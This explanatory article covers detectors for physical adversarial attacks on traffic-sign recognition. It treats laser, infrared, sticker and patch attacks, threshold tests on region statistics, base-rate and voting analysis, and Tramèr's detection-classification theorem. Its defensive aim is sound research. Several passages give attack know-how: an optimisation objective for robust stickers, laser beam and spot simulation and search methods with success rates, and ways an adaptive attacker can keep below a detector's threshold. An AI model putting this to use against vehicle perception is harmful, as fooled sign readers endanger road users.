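# Detecting physical adversarial perturbations by locating suspicious image regions and testing their statistics

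## What is planted in the scene, and how a two-step detector looks for it

A physical adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker makes to a real scene so that a computer-vision model misreads the camera's picture of it. In the usual example, a vehicle's camera photographs a road sign, software crops the sign out of the frame, and a neural network gives the crop a label such as "stop" or "speed limit 50". An attacker with no access to the vehicle can still interfere by putting a sticker on the sign or shining a light on it. Such a change is a planted perturbation, and the network it targets is the victim model.

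Some defences look for the perturbation in the picture itself. They first use ordinary image processing to pick out the pixels that seem disturbed. They then compute a simple number from those pixels, such as their share of the picture, and flag the picture if the number is abnormal. *Laser Guard* (Chi and Msahli, 2025) uses this two-step method to detect laser light. The method takes little computation, but sunlight and dirt also disturb pictures, so its value in a vehicle depends on how many attacks it catches while keeping false alarms and delay acceptably low.

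### Stickers, patches and light

*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 150 papers, traces research on adversarial images to a 2014 discovery by Szegedy and colleagues that small changes to an image can make a neural network mislabel it. This research began with digital attacks, in which the attacker edits the pixel values that enter the network, usually by amounts too small for a person to notice. A physical attacker cannot edit the image file, and so has to alter the object, the space between the object and the camera, or the camera itself.

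Stickers are the simplest way to alter the object. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and arranged them to resemble graffiti, which most people ignore. A classifier that the team had built gave the attackers' chosen wrong label in all the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. A printed patch is similar to a sticker. It is a block of computed pattern that the attacker fixes on or near the object.

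In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), printed signs also consistently fooled the commercial perception system of a production car in real driving. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports a larger set of measurements on commercial systems. Known attacks succeeded every time against certain functions of certain systems, but the overall success rate was much lower than academic work had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory by its location, so hiding it in later frames does not necessarily remove it.

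An attacker can use light to alter how a sign looks without touching it. SLAP (short-lived adversarial perturbations), one of the sign attacks in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025), projects a computed pattern onto the sign. In *Adversarial Laser Beam*, Duan, Mao and colleagues used 5-milliwatt hand-held laser pointers. They described a beam by its wavelength, position and angle in the picture, width and intensity, and had a program vary these values to lower the victim model's confidence in the correct label. When they reproduced the computed beams with real pointers, the attack success rate was 100% indoors and 77.43% outdoors. Hu (2022), in *Adversarial Laser Spot*, used spots of laser light instead of beams and reported that the attack works in daytime with low-cost equipment.

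Near-infrared light differs from all of these because people cannot see it. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Spectrum Strikes Back* that human vision ends at a wavelength of about 760 nanometres, while the CMOS sensors typical of vehicle cameras also respond to light between 780 and 1,000 nanometres. A sign under infrared light therefore looks normal to a pedestrian but red, purple or magenta in the camera's image. An optical filter in front of the sensor can block this light, but Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) write in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* that manufacturers often leave it out because it costs money and makes the camera work less well in the dark. Both teams built working attacks and detectors for them.

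### Why the change has to be large

Eykholt and colleagues set out what a pattern on a sign has to withstand. The camera's distance and angle change continuously as the car approaches, and light and weather vary. The attacker controls the surface of the sign but none of the background. Printers reproduce colours inexactly, and a change as faint as those in digital attacks may not register on the sensor at all. The team turned this list into a single optimisation problem, in which a computer searches for the perturbation δ that minimises

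λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[ J( f(x + T(M·δ)), y\* ) ]

The last term matters most because it makes the perturbation work across many views of the sign. In it, x is a picture of the sign from a collection that covers many distances, angles and lighting conditions, and T shifts and tilts the perturbation to match the sign in that picture. J measures how far the victim model f is from giving the label y\* that the attacker wants, and E takes the average over the collection, so a pattern that works in only one picture scores badly. The mask M confines the change to chosen parts of the sign, NPS (the non-printability score) penalises colours that a printer cannot produce, and the first term, with weight λ, keeps the change from growing larger than necessary.

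How large a patch must be depends on the task, but larger patches generally worked better in tests. In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025), patches used against a classifier of everyday photographs succeeded steadily more often as their size increased, approaching 100% at 64 × 64 pixels. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) describes tests with printed patches under real traffic lights. A patch 45 centimetres square stopped suppressing the detection of a red light as the camera moved away, while patches of 60 and 75 centimetres performed about equally well at every distance. On a self-driving research vehicle, the largest patch, 80 centimetres square, worked best. The vehicle patch in *CDUPatch* (2025) measures roughly 1.2 by 1.2 metres, about 30% of the vehicle's area.

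A patch's reliability depends on viewing distance and angle as well as its size. In the physical tests of *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), patches tended to have less effect at greater distances, though the effect sometimes spiked sharply, and some patches kept working at extreme angles. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, tested this more systematically by reconstructing real scenes in three dimensions and rendering a fixed patch from many viewpoints. Patches that worked in the view they were designed for often failed outside a narrow range of distances and angles. Yuan and Zhang checked the method against photographs of real patches in seven scenes and found 99.3% agreement on attack success. An attacker who needs to fool several frames of video from a moving car therefore has reason to make the perturbation stronger, which also makes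 it easier to find.

Digital perturbations leave much less to find. Shifting each pixel by two or three of 256 brightness levels barely changes the area of bright pixels or the overall contrast. Chi and Msahli's laser images, however, had large affected areas, high contrast and low variance. They call such attacks "cognitively stealthy but visually conspicuous". A passer-by may think nothing of a streak of light, but it occupies a measurable part of the picture. Infrared light is an extreme case, since it is invisible to the passer-by but bright in the camera's image.

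### From pixels to a flag

The detector first preprocesses the image to find a candidate region, the pixels that may belong to a perturbation. The designer chooses the preprocessing operations based on the kind of perturbation they expect. A brightness or colour threshold, which keeps only the pixels above a set level, suits laser and infrared light. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels, suits a busy printed pattern. A smoothing filter can remove isolated noisy pixels beforehand. Segmentation groups similar, connected pixels into regions, so that scattered marked pixels become a few objects with a size and an outline. The candidate region need not match the perturbation exactly, as long as the number the detector computes from it is still abnormal.

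That number is the region statistic. The simplest is area, as a share of the picture. Variance is the average squared difference between the pixels' brightness and their mean. It is close to zero in an evenly lit spot and high in a black-and-white pattern. Entropy measures how widely the brightness values spread. If a share pᵢ of the pixels has brightness level i, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A single tone has an entropy of 0 bits, and an equal mix of all 256 levels has 8 bits. Edge density is the share of pixels that lie on an edge. Some detectors count segments instead, as Zimmer and colleagues do for infrared patterns.

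The detector then compares the statistic with a threshold. The designer sets the threshold from benign images, which contain no planted perturbation but may well contain glare, dirt or a harmless sticker. Depending on the statistic, a suspicious value can be above the threshold (too much bright area) or below it (too little variance).

In an invented example, a detector examines sign crops of 100 by 100 pixels, and its filter marks every pixel close to the sensor's maximum brightness. In benign crops, the filter marks 2% of the pixels on average, with a standard deviation (the usual scatter from crop to crop) of 1.5 percentage points. In a new crop, a laser spot raises the marked share to 12%, or 1,200 pixels. The crop's z-score, its distance from the benign average in standard deviations, is (12 − 2) / 1.5, or about 6.7. This exceeds the designer's limit of 3, which corresponds to a marked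 share of 6.5%, so the detector flags the image.

On another day, glare from the low sun covers 8% of the crop of a clean sign. The z-score is (8 − 2) / 1.5 = 4, so the detector flags this image too. Raising the limit to 5 would let the glare pass, along with any laser spot that covers less than 9.5% of the crop. The designer could instead add more glare to the benign images. If that raised their average to 3% and their standard deviation to 4 points, the original laser spot would have a z-score of only 2.25, and the detector would miss it at a limit of 3. An attacker who knows the limit can also design an attack to score below it, which is called an adaptive attack. A black sticker of any size would add nothing to the count of bright pixels.

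A second statistic helps only if it differs between glare and an attack. Brightness variance is a poor choice in this example because a saturated laser spot and saturated glare are both nearly uniform. Kühr and colleagues therefore examine the colours around a saturated region, where infrared light leaves a tint that depends on the sensor.

When the detector flags a region, the vehicle can reject the reading and treat the sign as unread. This prevents a false label, but the vehicle then misses a stop sign just as if it were hidden, which may have been the attacker's aim. The vehicle can also mask the region and classify the rest of the picture, which works if enough of the sign remains visible. Or it can wait for another frame. Glare may move off the sign as the car advances, but a sticker stays in place, so waiting is better at clearing up false alarms than at defeating an attack. Zhang,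 Luo and colleagues (2025) also point out in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey) that tracking software, which links detections across frames, can carry an intermittent error through the frames in which the attack fails. Late recovery can be dangerous too. In the driving tests of *Fool the Stoplight*, the system sometimes recovered the correct red light at distances below 7 metres and then switched repeatedly between red and green, so the car alternated between holding its speed and braking fully.

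A detector's detection rate is the share of attacked images that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of benign images that it flags. A looser threshold raises both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Random guessing gives a diagonal line, and a good detector's curve climbs steeply at the left, where false alarms are rare. The equal-error rate is the false-alarm rate at the threshold where it equals the share of attacks missed. Precision is the share of flagged images that contain an attack, and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate. Precision depends on what share of the test images are attacked, so an F1 score from a test set that is half attacks does not apply to a road where attacks are rare.

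The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the victim model gets wrong. When a detector is running, only the errors it doesn't flag count. If an attack fools the model on 80 of 100 images and the detector flags 60 of those 80, the attack success rate drops from 80% to 20%. Latency is the time the detector adds between frame capture and a usable decision.

### Neighbouring defences

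Other defences against the same attacks work differently. A trained patch detector such as NAPGuard is a neural network that has learned from examples what patches look like, whereas a two-step detector applies explicit rules to a measured quantity. Other methods repair the picture and pass it on without deciding whether an attack took place. SAC, for example, segments suspicious regions and masks them out. Defences that act on suspicious content can do harm when they are wrong. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that NutNet, which uses a generative model to find adversarial content, reduced the detection of benign traffic signs to 4%. Consistency checks compare one source of information with another, such as successive frames of video, or the camera with radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser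 pulses). Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, a different survey with the same short title, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found a lack of defences that take consistency between sensors into account. Their simulation combined an infrared laser with false lidar signals to create phantom objects that both sensors appeared to confirm.

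## What statistical theory says about a threshold test

Comparing a region statistic S with a threshold t is a statistical test. The formulas below assume that high values of S are the suspicious ones. S varies from one benign image to the next, and its values follow some probability distribution p. In attacked images, they follow another distribution, q. The false-alarm rate and the detection rate are the shares of p and q above the threshold:

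false-alarm rate = P(S > t | benign image)

detection rate = P(S > t | attacked image)

Statisticians call a false alarm a type I error and a missed attack a type II error.

### Known attacks and chosen attacks

*Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (Yasodharan and Loiseau, 2019) summarises a result by Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson that identifies the best test when the designer knows both distributions. Among tests that stay within the designer's limit on the false-alarm rate, the best one misses the fewest attacks. It computes the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x), which is how many times more probable the observation x is under attack than without one, and flags the image if the ratio exceeds a constant.

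When the likelihood ratio rises with S, the likelihood ratio test is the same as a threshold on S. This condition is plausible when S is bright area and the attack is a laser spot, since a larger bright area makes a laser more likely. The condition fails for variance if some attackers use uniform spots of light and others use busy printed patterns. Very low and very high variance are then both suspicious, so the best test needs two thresholds.

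The Neyman–Pearson result requires the designer to know q, but the attacker chooses q. In the previous section's invented example, bright pixels cover 2% of a benign crop on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and the detector flags crops above 6.5%. Assume that the percentages for benign and attacked crops are both normally distributed with this standard deviation. If a laser spot raises the average to 12%, the detector flags more than 99.9% of attacked crops. If the attacker narrows the beam until attacked crops average 5%, the detection rate drops to 16%. The false-alarm rate remains 0.13%, so the designer could not detect this drop from benign images alone.

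Barni and Tondi (2013), in *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data*, treat the problem as a game between a defender and an attacker. The defender has to keep the false-alarm rate below a limit. The attacker starts with data from a different source and alters it to pass the test, but can alter it only by a limited amount. The defender may use only how often each symbol occurs in the data, which for an image would be its histogram of brightness levels. The best defence in this game is to measure how far the observed histogram P is from the benign distribution P₀, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

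D(P‖P₀) = Σₐ P(a) log₂ [ P(a) / P₀(a) ]

The sum runs over the brightness levels a. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The defender raises an alarm when the divergence exceeds a threshold that depends on the permitted false-alarm rate. The threshold does not depend on the attacker's source or strategy, which supports the common practice of setting thresholds from benign images alone.

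The attacker's best reply is to make the permitted alteration that minimises the divergence. If this is enough to pass the test, more data will not help the defender push the miss rate towards zero. Barni and Tondi call the set of sources for which this happens the indistinguishability region. They also prove that the attacker is better off when both sides know the benign distribution only from a sample, as they would in practice. Their results apply in the limit of very long sequences of independent symbols, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph depend strongly on each other. The game therefore supports a way of designing detectors but does not predict a detection rate for a real camera.

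### Setting the threshold from benign images

The false-alarm rate of a three-standard-deviation limit depends on the shape of the benign distribution. In a normal distribution, 0.13% of values lie more than three standard deviations above the mean. If the shape is unknown, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the rate is at most 1/(1 + 3²), or 10%. Bright area is unlikely to be normally distributed, since most crops contain little of it and a few crops with low sun contain a great deal.

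Setting the threshold at a quantile requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution of S. The designer computes S for a sample of benign images, sorts the values and places the threshold so that only a chosen share of them lies above it. With 999 images and a target of 1%, the threshold is the 990th value in ascending order, which leaves nine values above it. The value for a new benign image from the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when ranked with the other 999. Only a value in the top ten places can exceed the threshold, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 1%.

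A designer with few benign images cannot set a threshold that reliably meets a low false-alarm target. If the designer has 54 benign images and picks the lowest threshold that none of them exceeds, which is the highest value among them, a new benign image still has a 1 in 55 chance (1.8%) of exceeding it. That rate is an average over all the samples the designer might have collected, so an unlucky sample gives a higher one.

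A confidence bound shows how much higher. Zimmer and colleagues had no false alarms on 54 benign images from a stationary camera. If the true false-alarm rate is r, and the images are independent, the probability of seeing no false alarms is (1 − r)⁵⁴. This probability falls to 5% when

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/54) ≈ 5.4%

At the usual one-sided 95% confidence level, the data are therefore compatible with a detector that flags one benign image in 19. The bound still holds if the designer set the threshold just above the highest of the 54 values.

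As a rule of thumb, showing that the false-alarm rate is below r takes about 3/r benign images with no false alarms. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 images, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. Kühr and colleagues reported false-alarm rates between 0 and 0.03% for their infrared detector in tests on more than 180,000 images, benign and attacked together. Only a test with many thousands of benign images can support a figure that low. The formula assumes independent images, so the number of images overstates the evidence when many of them show the same sign under the same light.

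All these guarantees require future benign images to resemble the sample. In *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data*, Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues (2023) measured what can happen when they do not. They chose thresholds using AdvNet, a set of photographs of clean and stickered signs, then applied them to videos they had recorded with a phone. One of their detectors, VisionGuard, brightens the picture and flags it if the victim model's output changes too much. With a victim model trained on German signs, the threshold gave 4% false alarms and 95% detection on AdvNet. On the videos of stop signs, the same threshold flagged 14.2% of the clean frames and 77.2% of the attacked ones.

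The false-alarm rate of a second detector, which compares the network's internal activations with those for its training images, rose from 8% on AdvNet to 26.2% on the same videos. With a victim model for American signs, VisionGuard's rate instead fell from 19% on AdvNet to between 7.4% and 14.6% on the videos, depending on the sign. A designer who knows only the AdvNet rate therefore cannot tell whether the rate on the videos will be higher or lower.

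### Many windows, few attacks

A false-alarm rate also depends on what the detector counts as one test. Some detectors examine an image through many small windows and flag the whole image if any window looks abnormal. If each of 100 independent windows has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the rate for the image is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

To bring the image's rate down to 0.1%, the designer has to set each window's rate to about 0.001%, which raises the threshold and lets weaker perturbations through. Overlapping windows usually trigger together, so the true rate for the image is often lower than this calculation suggests. It cannot exceed the sum of the windows' rates, which is 10% in this case.

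The rarity of attacks causes a larger problem. On images from a moving vehicle, Zimmer and colleagues' detector caught 74.7% of attacks and flagged 3.36% of benign images. Suppose that an attacker has tampered with one sign in 10,000 and that the detector makes one decision per sign. Of a million signs, 100 are attacked, and the detector flags about 75 of them. It also flags about 33,600 of the 999,900 benign signs. The share of alarms that are real is

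(0.747 × 0.0001) / (0.747 × 0.0001 + 0.0336 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.22%

or about one alarm in 450. The figure of one sign in 10,000 is an assumption, and a generous one. If the attacker has tampered with one sign in a million, about one alarm in 45,000 is real.

The same detector looks far better on its own test set of 1,158 attacked and 476 benign images, where about 98% of its alarms were real. The difference comes entirely from the share of attacked images, which was 71% in the test set. An alarm from this detector multiplies the odds of an attack by about 22 (0.747 / 0.0336). That makes an attack likely when attacks are common, but still unlikely when the starting odds are one in 10,000.

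Even if the detector caught every attack, the result would barely change, and only 0.3% of alarms would be real at this false-alarm rate. For half of the alarms to be real at the original detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to 0.0075%, or one benign sign in about 13,000. Until the rate is that low, the vehicle needs to respond to alarms in a way that does little harm when there is no attack.

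### Voting over several frames

A camera photographs the same sign many times as the car approaches, so a detector can combine its decisions. Suppose that the vehicle responds only if the detector flags at least six of ten frames. If the detector flags each frame independently with probability d, the probability of a response is

Σ C(10, k) dᵏ (1 − d)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 6, …, 10

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of ten. For an attacked sign, d is 0.747 and the result is about 92%. For a benign sign, d is 0.0336 and the result is about 3 in 10 million. Voting would thus improve both rates at once. With one attacked sign in 10,000, more than 99% of the responses would be to real attacks.

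But frames of the same sign are not independent. A reflection, a patch of dirt or a harmless sticker that causes a false alarm in one frame is usually still there in the next. In the extreme case, all ten frames give the same result, and voting leaves the false-alarm rate at 3.36%.

Even a small number of persistent false alarms can cancel most of the benefit. Suppose that 1% of benign signs have a harmless sticker that makes the detector flag 90% of their frames, and that it flags about 2.5% of the frames of all other benign signs. The average is still 3.36%, but the six-of-ten rule gives a false alarm on nearly every stickered sign, or about 1% of all benign signs. That rate is about 37,000 times the rate for independent frames, and fewer than 1% of the responses would be to real attacks. Missed attacks can also persist, for example while a sign is too distant for the detector to segment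 properly.

Kaur and colleagues tested voting on real videos. Their starting point was VisionGuard, which works on one frame at a time:

1. The victim model classifies the frame and gives a probability for each possible label.
2. VisionGuard brightens the frame, and the victim model classifies it again.
3. VisionGuard computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities in both directions and keeps the smaller value.
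4. It flags the frame if this value exceeds the threshold.

Brightening should not change the label of a clean sign but may disrupt the effect of adversarial stickers, so VisionGuard tests the victim model's behaviour rather than a candidate region. The new version, VisionGuard\*, flags the current frame if VisionGuard flagged at least half of the recent ones. This voting step works with any detector.

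The team also derived a condition under which voting is certain to help. If the single-frame detector is right with probability a, where a is above one half, and its results are independent, then voting over L frames is more accurate than a single frame whenever

L > 2 [ ln 2 − ln(1 − a) ] / (2a − 1)²

The condition requires 10 frames for a detector that is right 90% of the time and 81 frames for one that is right 60% of the time. The paper's figure gives roughly half these values, which does not match the formula. The condition is cautious because it comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, so a vote over fewer frames may also help.

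For the test, the team filmed clean and stickered stop, yield and speed-limit signs in daylight at 30 frames per second. The videos lasted about 12 seconds and began about 15 metres from the sign. The stickers followed the method of Eykholt and colleagues, and the victim model for American signs labelled only 1.6% of the attacked stop-sign frames correctly. The table shows VisionGuard\*'s results with this model, averaged over the videos of each sign.

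| Sign | False alarms, one frame | False alarms, 10 frames | False alarms, all frames | Detection, one frame | Detection, 10 frames | Detection, all frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 12.6% | 11.4% | 7.0% | 97.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Speed limit 35 | 14.6% | 12.6% | 1.4% | 95.8% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Yield | 7.4% | 3.0% | 0% | 86.3% | 89.8% | 83.3% |

Voting helped in most cases, but by much less than it would with independent frames. With a single-frame false-alarm rate of 12.6%, a vote over ten independent frames would give a false alarm less than 1% of the time, but the measured rate on clean stop signs was 11.4%. The false alarms evidently came in long runs or were concentrated in particular videos. Voting over all frames seen so far reduced false alarms more, though it made detection of attacked yield signs slightly worse.

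The results for clean signs come from only five videos of each sign. The hundreds of frames in a video provide little evidence about how the detector would treat a different sign on a different day. If each video counts as one trial, zero false alarms in five trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 45%, by the same calculation as for the 54 images.

Voting can also make a poor detector worse. Kaur and colleagues tested voting with a detector that smooths an image by an amount based on its entropy and flags the image if the label changes. This detector flagged only 34% of the frames of attacked speed-limit signs. A majority vote over all frames lowered the detection rate to 11.2%, because the majority was usually wrong. An attacker who can keep the single-frame detection rate below one half therefore benefits from a majority vote.

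Computing the vote took about 8 microseconds for ten frames, compared with 18 milliseconds for VisionGuard to check one frame on a server processor. However, collecting ten frames at 30 frames per second takes a third of a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 4.6 metres. The method also needs tracking software to establish that all the frames show the same sign, and the team assumed perfect tracking.

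### Why detection may be as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that under certain assumptions, detecting adversarial examples and classifying them correctly are almost equally hard. Many researchers have regarded detection as the easier defence, because recognising that something is wrong seems to require less than recovering the correct label.

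The proof treats the victim model and the detector as a single system f that either labels an image or rejects it, written ⊥. It also needs a metric d, a rule for measuring how far apart two images are, such as the largest change in any pixel. The system is robust on an image x with true label y if it labels x correctly and gives no wrong label to any image within a distance ε of x. It may reject the altered images but not x itself. The system's robust risk is the share of images on which it fails this standard:

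R(ε) = E[ max over x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε of 1{ f(x) ≠ y or f(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥} } ]

The term in braces is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and E averages over images. The maximum makes this a worst-case measure, so a single successful perturbation within distance ε counts as a failure, however hard it would be to find.

Tramèr shows how to turn any such system into a classifier that never rejects an input and that resists perturbations half as large. Suppose an attacker has changed an image x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. The new classifier runs the original system on x̂ and uses its label if it gives one. If the system rejects x̂, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and uses the label the system gives that image.

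The search always succeeds if the original system is robust on x, because x lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. The search may find some other image x′ first, but x′ is also within ε/2 of x̂, so by the triangle inequality it is within ε of x. The original system gives no wrong labels within that distance, so the label of x′ is correct. The argument resembles the standard result that an error-correcting code able to detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

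A similar construction works in reverse, turning a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 into a detector that is robust up to ε. The detector rejects any image within ε/2 of another image that the classifier labels differently. It may also reject clean images on which the classifier was not robust.

The classifier in the first construction is impractical because it has to search an enormous set of images each time the system rejects an image. No known method can do this search reliably in reasonable time for a neural network. The theorem therefore does not rule out that robust detection is easier than robust classification in practice. Tramèr doubts that this matters much. His argument, which is not part of the proof, is that the construction needs no additional training data, and current evidence suggests that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power.

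Tramèr used the result to check the published claims for 14 detectors, none of them specific to physical attacks. He added each detector's false-alarm rate, its miss rate and the victim model's ordinary error rate to get an upper limit on the robust risk, then compared the implied classifier with the best existing one. For 12 of the 14, the implied classifier was far better than any researchers had built. One detector's results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, implied a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance where the best known classifier achieved 30%.

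The most likely explanation is that the detectors' evaluations were too weak. Most used a fixed set of attacks that were not designed to evade the detector, and other researchers later broke several of the detectors with stronger attacks. Tramèr finds the claims especially surprising because many of these detectors rely on simple statistical tests. For defences with mathematically proven robustness, the results for detectors and classifiers closely matched the theorem. The best classifier achieved 39% robust accuracy for changes of up to 4 brightness levels out of 255, and the best detector achieved 37% for changes of up to 8.

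### What changes when the attacker is physical

The theorem assumes that the attacker can make any change within distance ε. An attacker with a laser pointer can make only the changes that a beam of light produces on a real surface, and these must still cause errors as the camera moves. A detector for laser light can therefore be useful without resisting every possible change to the pixels. Tramèr's construction fails for such a detector, because the search may find an image that no laser could produce and that the system labels wrongly.

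Tramèr acknowledges a further difficulty with patches. Researchers usually measure a patch by the number of pixels in one connected block, but this measure is not a metric because it violates the triangle inequality, which the proof requires. If one small patch changes the top left corner of an image and another changes the bottom right, a single block covering both must be nearly as large as the image. A plain count of changed pixels is a metric, so the theorem would apply to a detector claimed to resist any change to a given number of pixels, wherever they were.

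Yasodharan and Loiseau's game shows how a defender could benefit from limits on the attacker. The attacker chooses a distribution from a restricted set, each of which carries a penalty, and the defender sees a number of independent samples from it before deciding. The benign distribution lies outside the set, so the attacker cannot imitate it exactly. If it is also far enough from the set, both error rates fall exponentially as the number of samples grows, at the same rate as if the attacker always used the distribution with the lowest penalty. For a physical attacker, the restricted set would be the values of S that a working perturbation can produce, and the penalty might reflect the equipment needed or the risk of being noticed.

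Road signs may not meet these conditions. The benign distribution is broad because it includes glare, dirt and harmless stickers, and a sticker that fools the victim model can have the same area and variance as one that does not. Samples from successive frames are also far from independent. A region statistic reduces an image to a single number, so many patterns share any given value, and the attacker needs only one that fools the victim model and has an ordinary value of S. The pattern must also work from many distances and angles, which rules out some candidates, but theory does not determine how many remain.

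## Tests on simulated laser light

An attacker has fewer choices with a laser pointer than with a printer. A few numbers can describe the light a laser adds to a picture, so a program can draw that light onto ordinary photographs and produce thousands of attacked images without a laser. Chi and Msahli built Laser Guard to recognise laser attacks, and *Blinded by the Beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) describes another detector for them. Both detect beams and spots of light. Duan's and Hu's teams developed the standard simulations of these, and how the simulations draw light affects what a detector can measure.

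### How the beam simulation works

Duan and colleagues treat a beam as a straight line across the picture, y = tan(r)·x + b, where r is the angle of the line and b sets its position. Their program picks a wavelength between 380 and 750 nanometres, which covers visible light, and converts it into a mixture of red, green and blue. It then colours each pixel according to its distance d from the line, for a beam of width w:

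- If d is at most w/2, the pixel gets the full colour.
- If d is between w/2 and 5w, the colour fades with the square of the distance.
- If d is more than 5w, the pixel gets no colour.

The program adds this layer of colour to the photograph and clips pixel values at the maximum. Intensity is also a parameter, but the team held it at 1.0 while testing the others and left its effects for later work.

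The program searches for a beam that fools the victim model by starting from random values and repeatedly changing one of them by a small step. It keeps a change if the model's confidence in the correct label falls, and it stops when the label changes. This search can get stuck, so the program restarts it from new random values. The team tested the attack on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday pictures. The attack success rate was 72.8% with a single start and 95.1% with 200 starts. The 200-start version queried the victim model 834 times per image on average.

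A simulated beam can fool a classifier without any search for the best settings. The team drew the same 20-pixel beam at 45 degrees on 1,000 photographs and changed only its colour. The success rate ranged from 34.0% at 380 nanometres (violet) to 58.9% at 580 nanometres (yellow).

Beam width affected success less than one might expect. A violet beam one pixel wide succeeded on 30.8% of images, and one 40 pixels wide succeeded on 47.7%. The team describes 40 pixels as at most a tenth of the image, which implies images about 400 pixels across. At full colour, the narrow beam would therefore cover about 0.3% of the image and the wide one roughly 10%.

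These figures for fixed beams probably overstate the effect of the light, because they probably include photographs that the victim model would have mislabelled anyway. Duan and colleagues describe the photographs for the colour test as randomly collected, but specify that the model had already labelled every photograph in the main test correctly. The model's ordinary error rate is about 22%. If the fixed-beam figures include those errors, the narrow beam added only about 9 percentage points and the wide beam about 26, so shrinking the beam to avoid an area threshold would greatly weaken the attack. If the figures exclude ordinary errors, shrinking the beam would weaken the attack much less.

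### How the spot simulation works

Hu defines a laser spot by its colour and the position of its centre. The program does not vary the spot's size or brightness. It blends a group of circular spots into the photograph.

In the simulated tests, the program placed between 10 and 50 spots at random. The attack succeeded on 87.7% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with green spots, 82.6% with red, 78.7% with blue and 75.8% with random colours, after an average of 143 to 241 queries per image. It succeeded on about half of the images with 15 spots and about 70% with 35.

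Hu's team used a genetic algorithm only for the physical tests. It works as follows:

1. The program generates a set of random spot arrangements, with every spot on the target object.
2. It measures the victim model's confidence in the correct label for each arrangement.
3. It replaces the least effective tenth of the arrangements with copies of the most effective tenth.
4. It combines parts of different arrangements and makes occasional random changes.
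5. It repeats these steps until an arrangement fools the victim model or it reaches a set number of rounds.

The team then reproduced the chosen arrangement with ten green laser pointers on ten tripods. The attack always succeeded indoors. On an outdoor stop sign, it succeeded 80.56% of the time from straight ahead, 77.78% at 30 degrees and 41.67% at 45 degrees. These percentages equal 29, 28 and 15 out of 36, so the team may have taken as few as 36 photographs at each angle.

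The ten tripods limit an attacker at a roadside, whereas a simulated image can have 50 spots without extra equipment. Other things being equal, 50 spots cover five times the area of ten, so a detector that relies on area may do better on simulated images than on a real sign with as many spots as Hu's team could produce. Hu calls the lit area tiny and writes that people can hardly see 15 spots in a picture, but Chi and Msahli list a large affected area among the typical features of laser attacks.

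### Why simulated light is easy to measure

Clipping explains why a simulated beam can have low variance. In an invented example, the red paint of a stop sign has the colour values (180, 20, 30) for red, green and blue, on a scale from 0 to 255, and its white lettering has the values (230, 230, 230). A common formula for converting colour to grey brightness is

0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

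It gives the paint a brightness of 69 and the lettering 230. In a region that is half paint and half lettering, the variance is ((230 − 69) / 2)², or about 6,480.

A pure green beam at full intensity adds 255 to every green value, and clipping sets them all to 255. This erases the sign's pattern from the green values and reduces their variance to zero. The paint now has a brightness of 207 and the lettering 245, so the brightness variance drops to about 360, one-eighteenth of what it was. The region's average brightness rises from about 150 to 226, which increases its contrast with the rest of the sign.

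The same method works poorly on blue light because blue contributes little to grey brightness. A pure blue beam lowers the variance by only about a quarter, to 4,780, and raises the average brightness by 14. A detector that converts the picture to grey first could easily miss this beam, but one that examines the blue values separately would find the same uniform region as before. A pure red beam changes the paint from (180, 20, 30) to (255, 20, 30), which is still red, so a filter that looks for red light would have trouble separating the beam from the sign.

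### Laser Guard

Chi and Msahli assembled a benchmark of thousands of images attacked with laser beams or spots. They based their detector, Laser Guard, on the distinct patterns, large affected area, high contrast and low variance of these images. It follows the two-step method, can run alongside an existing victim model and takes tens of milliseconds per image. According to Télécom Paris' *PhD defense Lijun Chi* (2025), Chi's doctoral thesis also proposes Laser Shield, which uses polarisers to block laser light.

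Laser Guard caught about 70–75% of the attacked street signs and 80% of the other attacked objects. In simulation, Duan and colleagues' searched beam fooled the victim model on 95.1% of images. If Laser Guard flagged 70–75% of the successes of an equally strong attack, the attack would still cause an unflagged error on about 24–29% of images. This estimate is rough because it combines results from two different sets of images.

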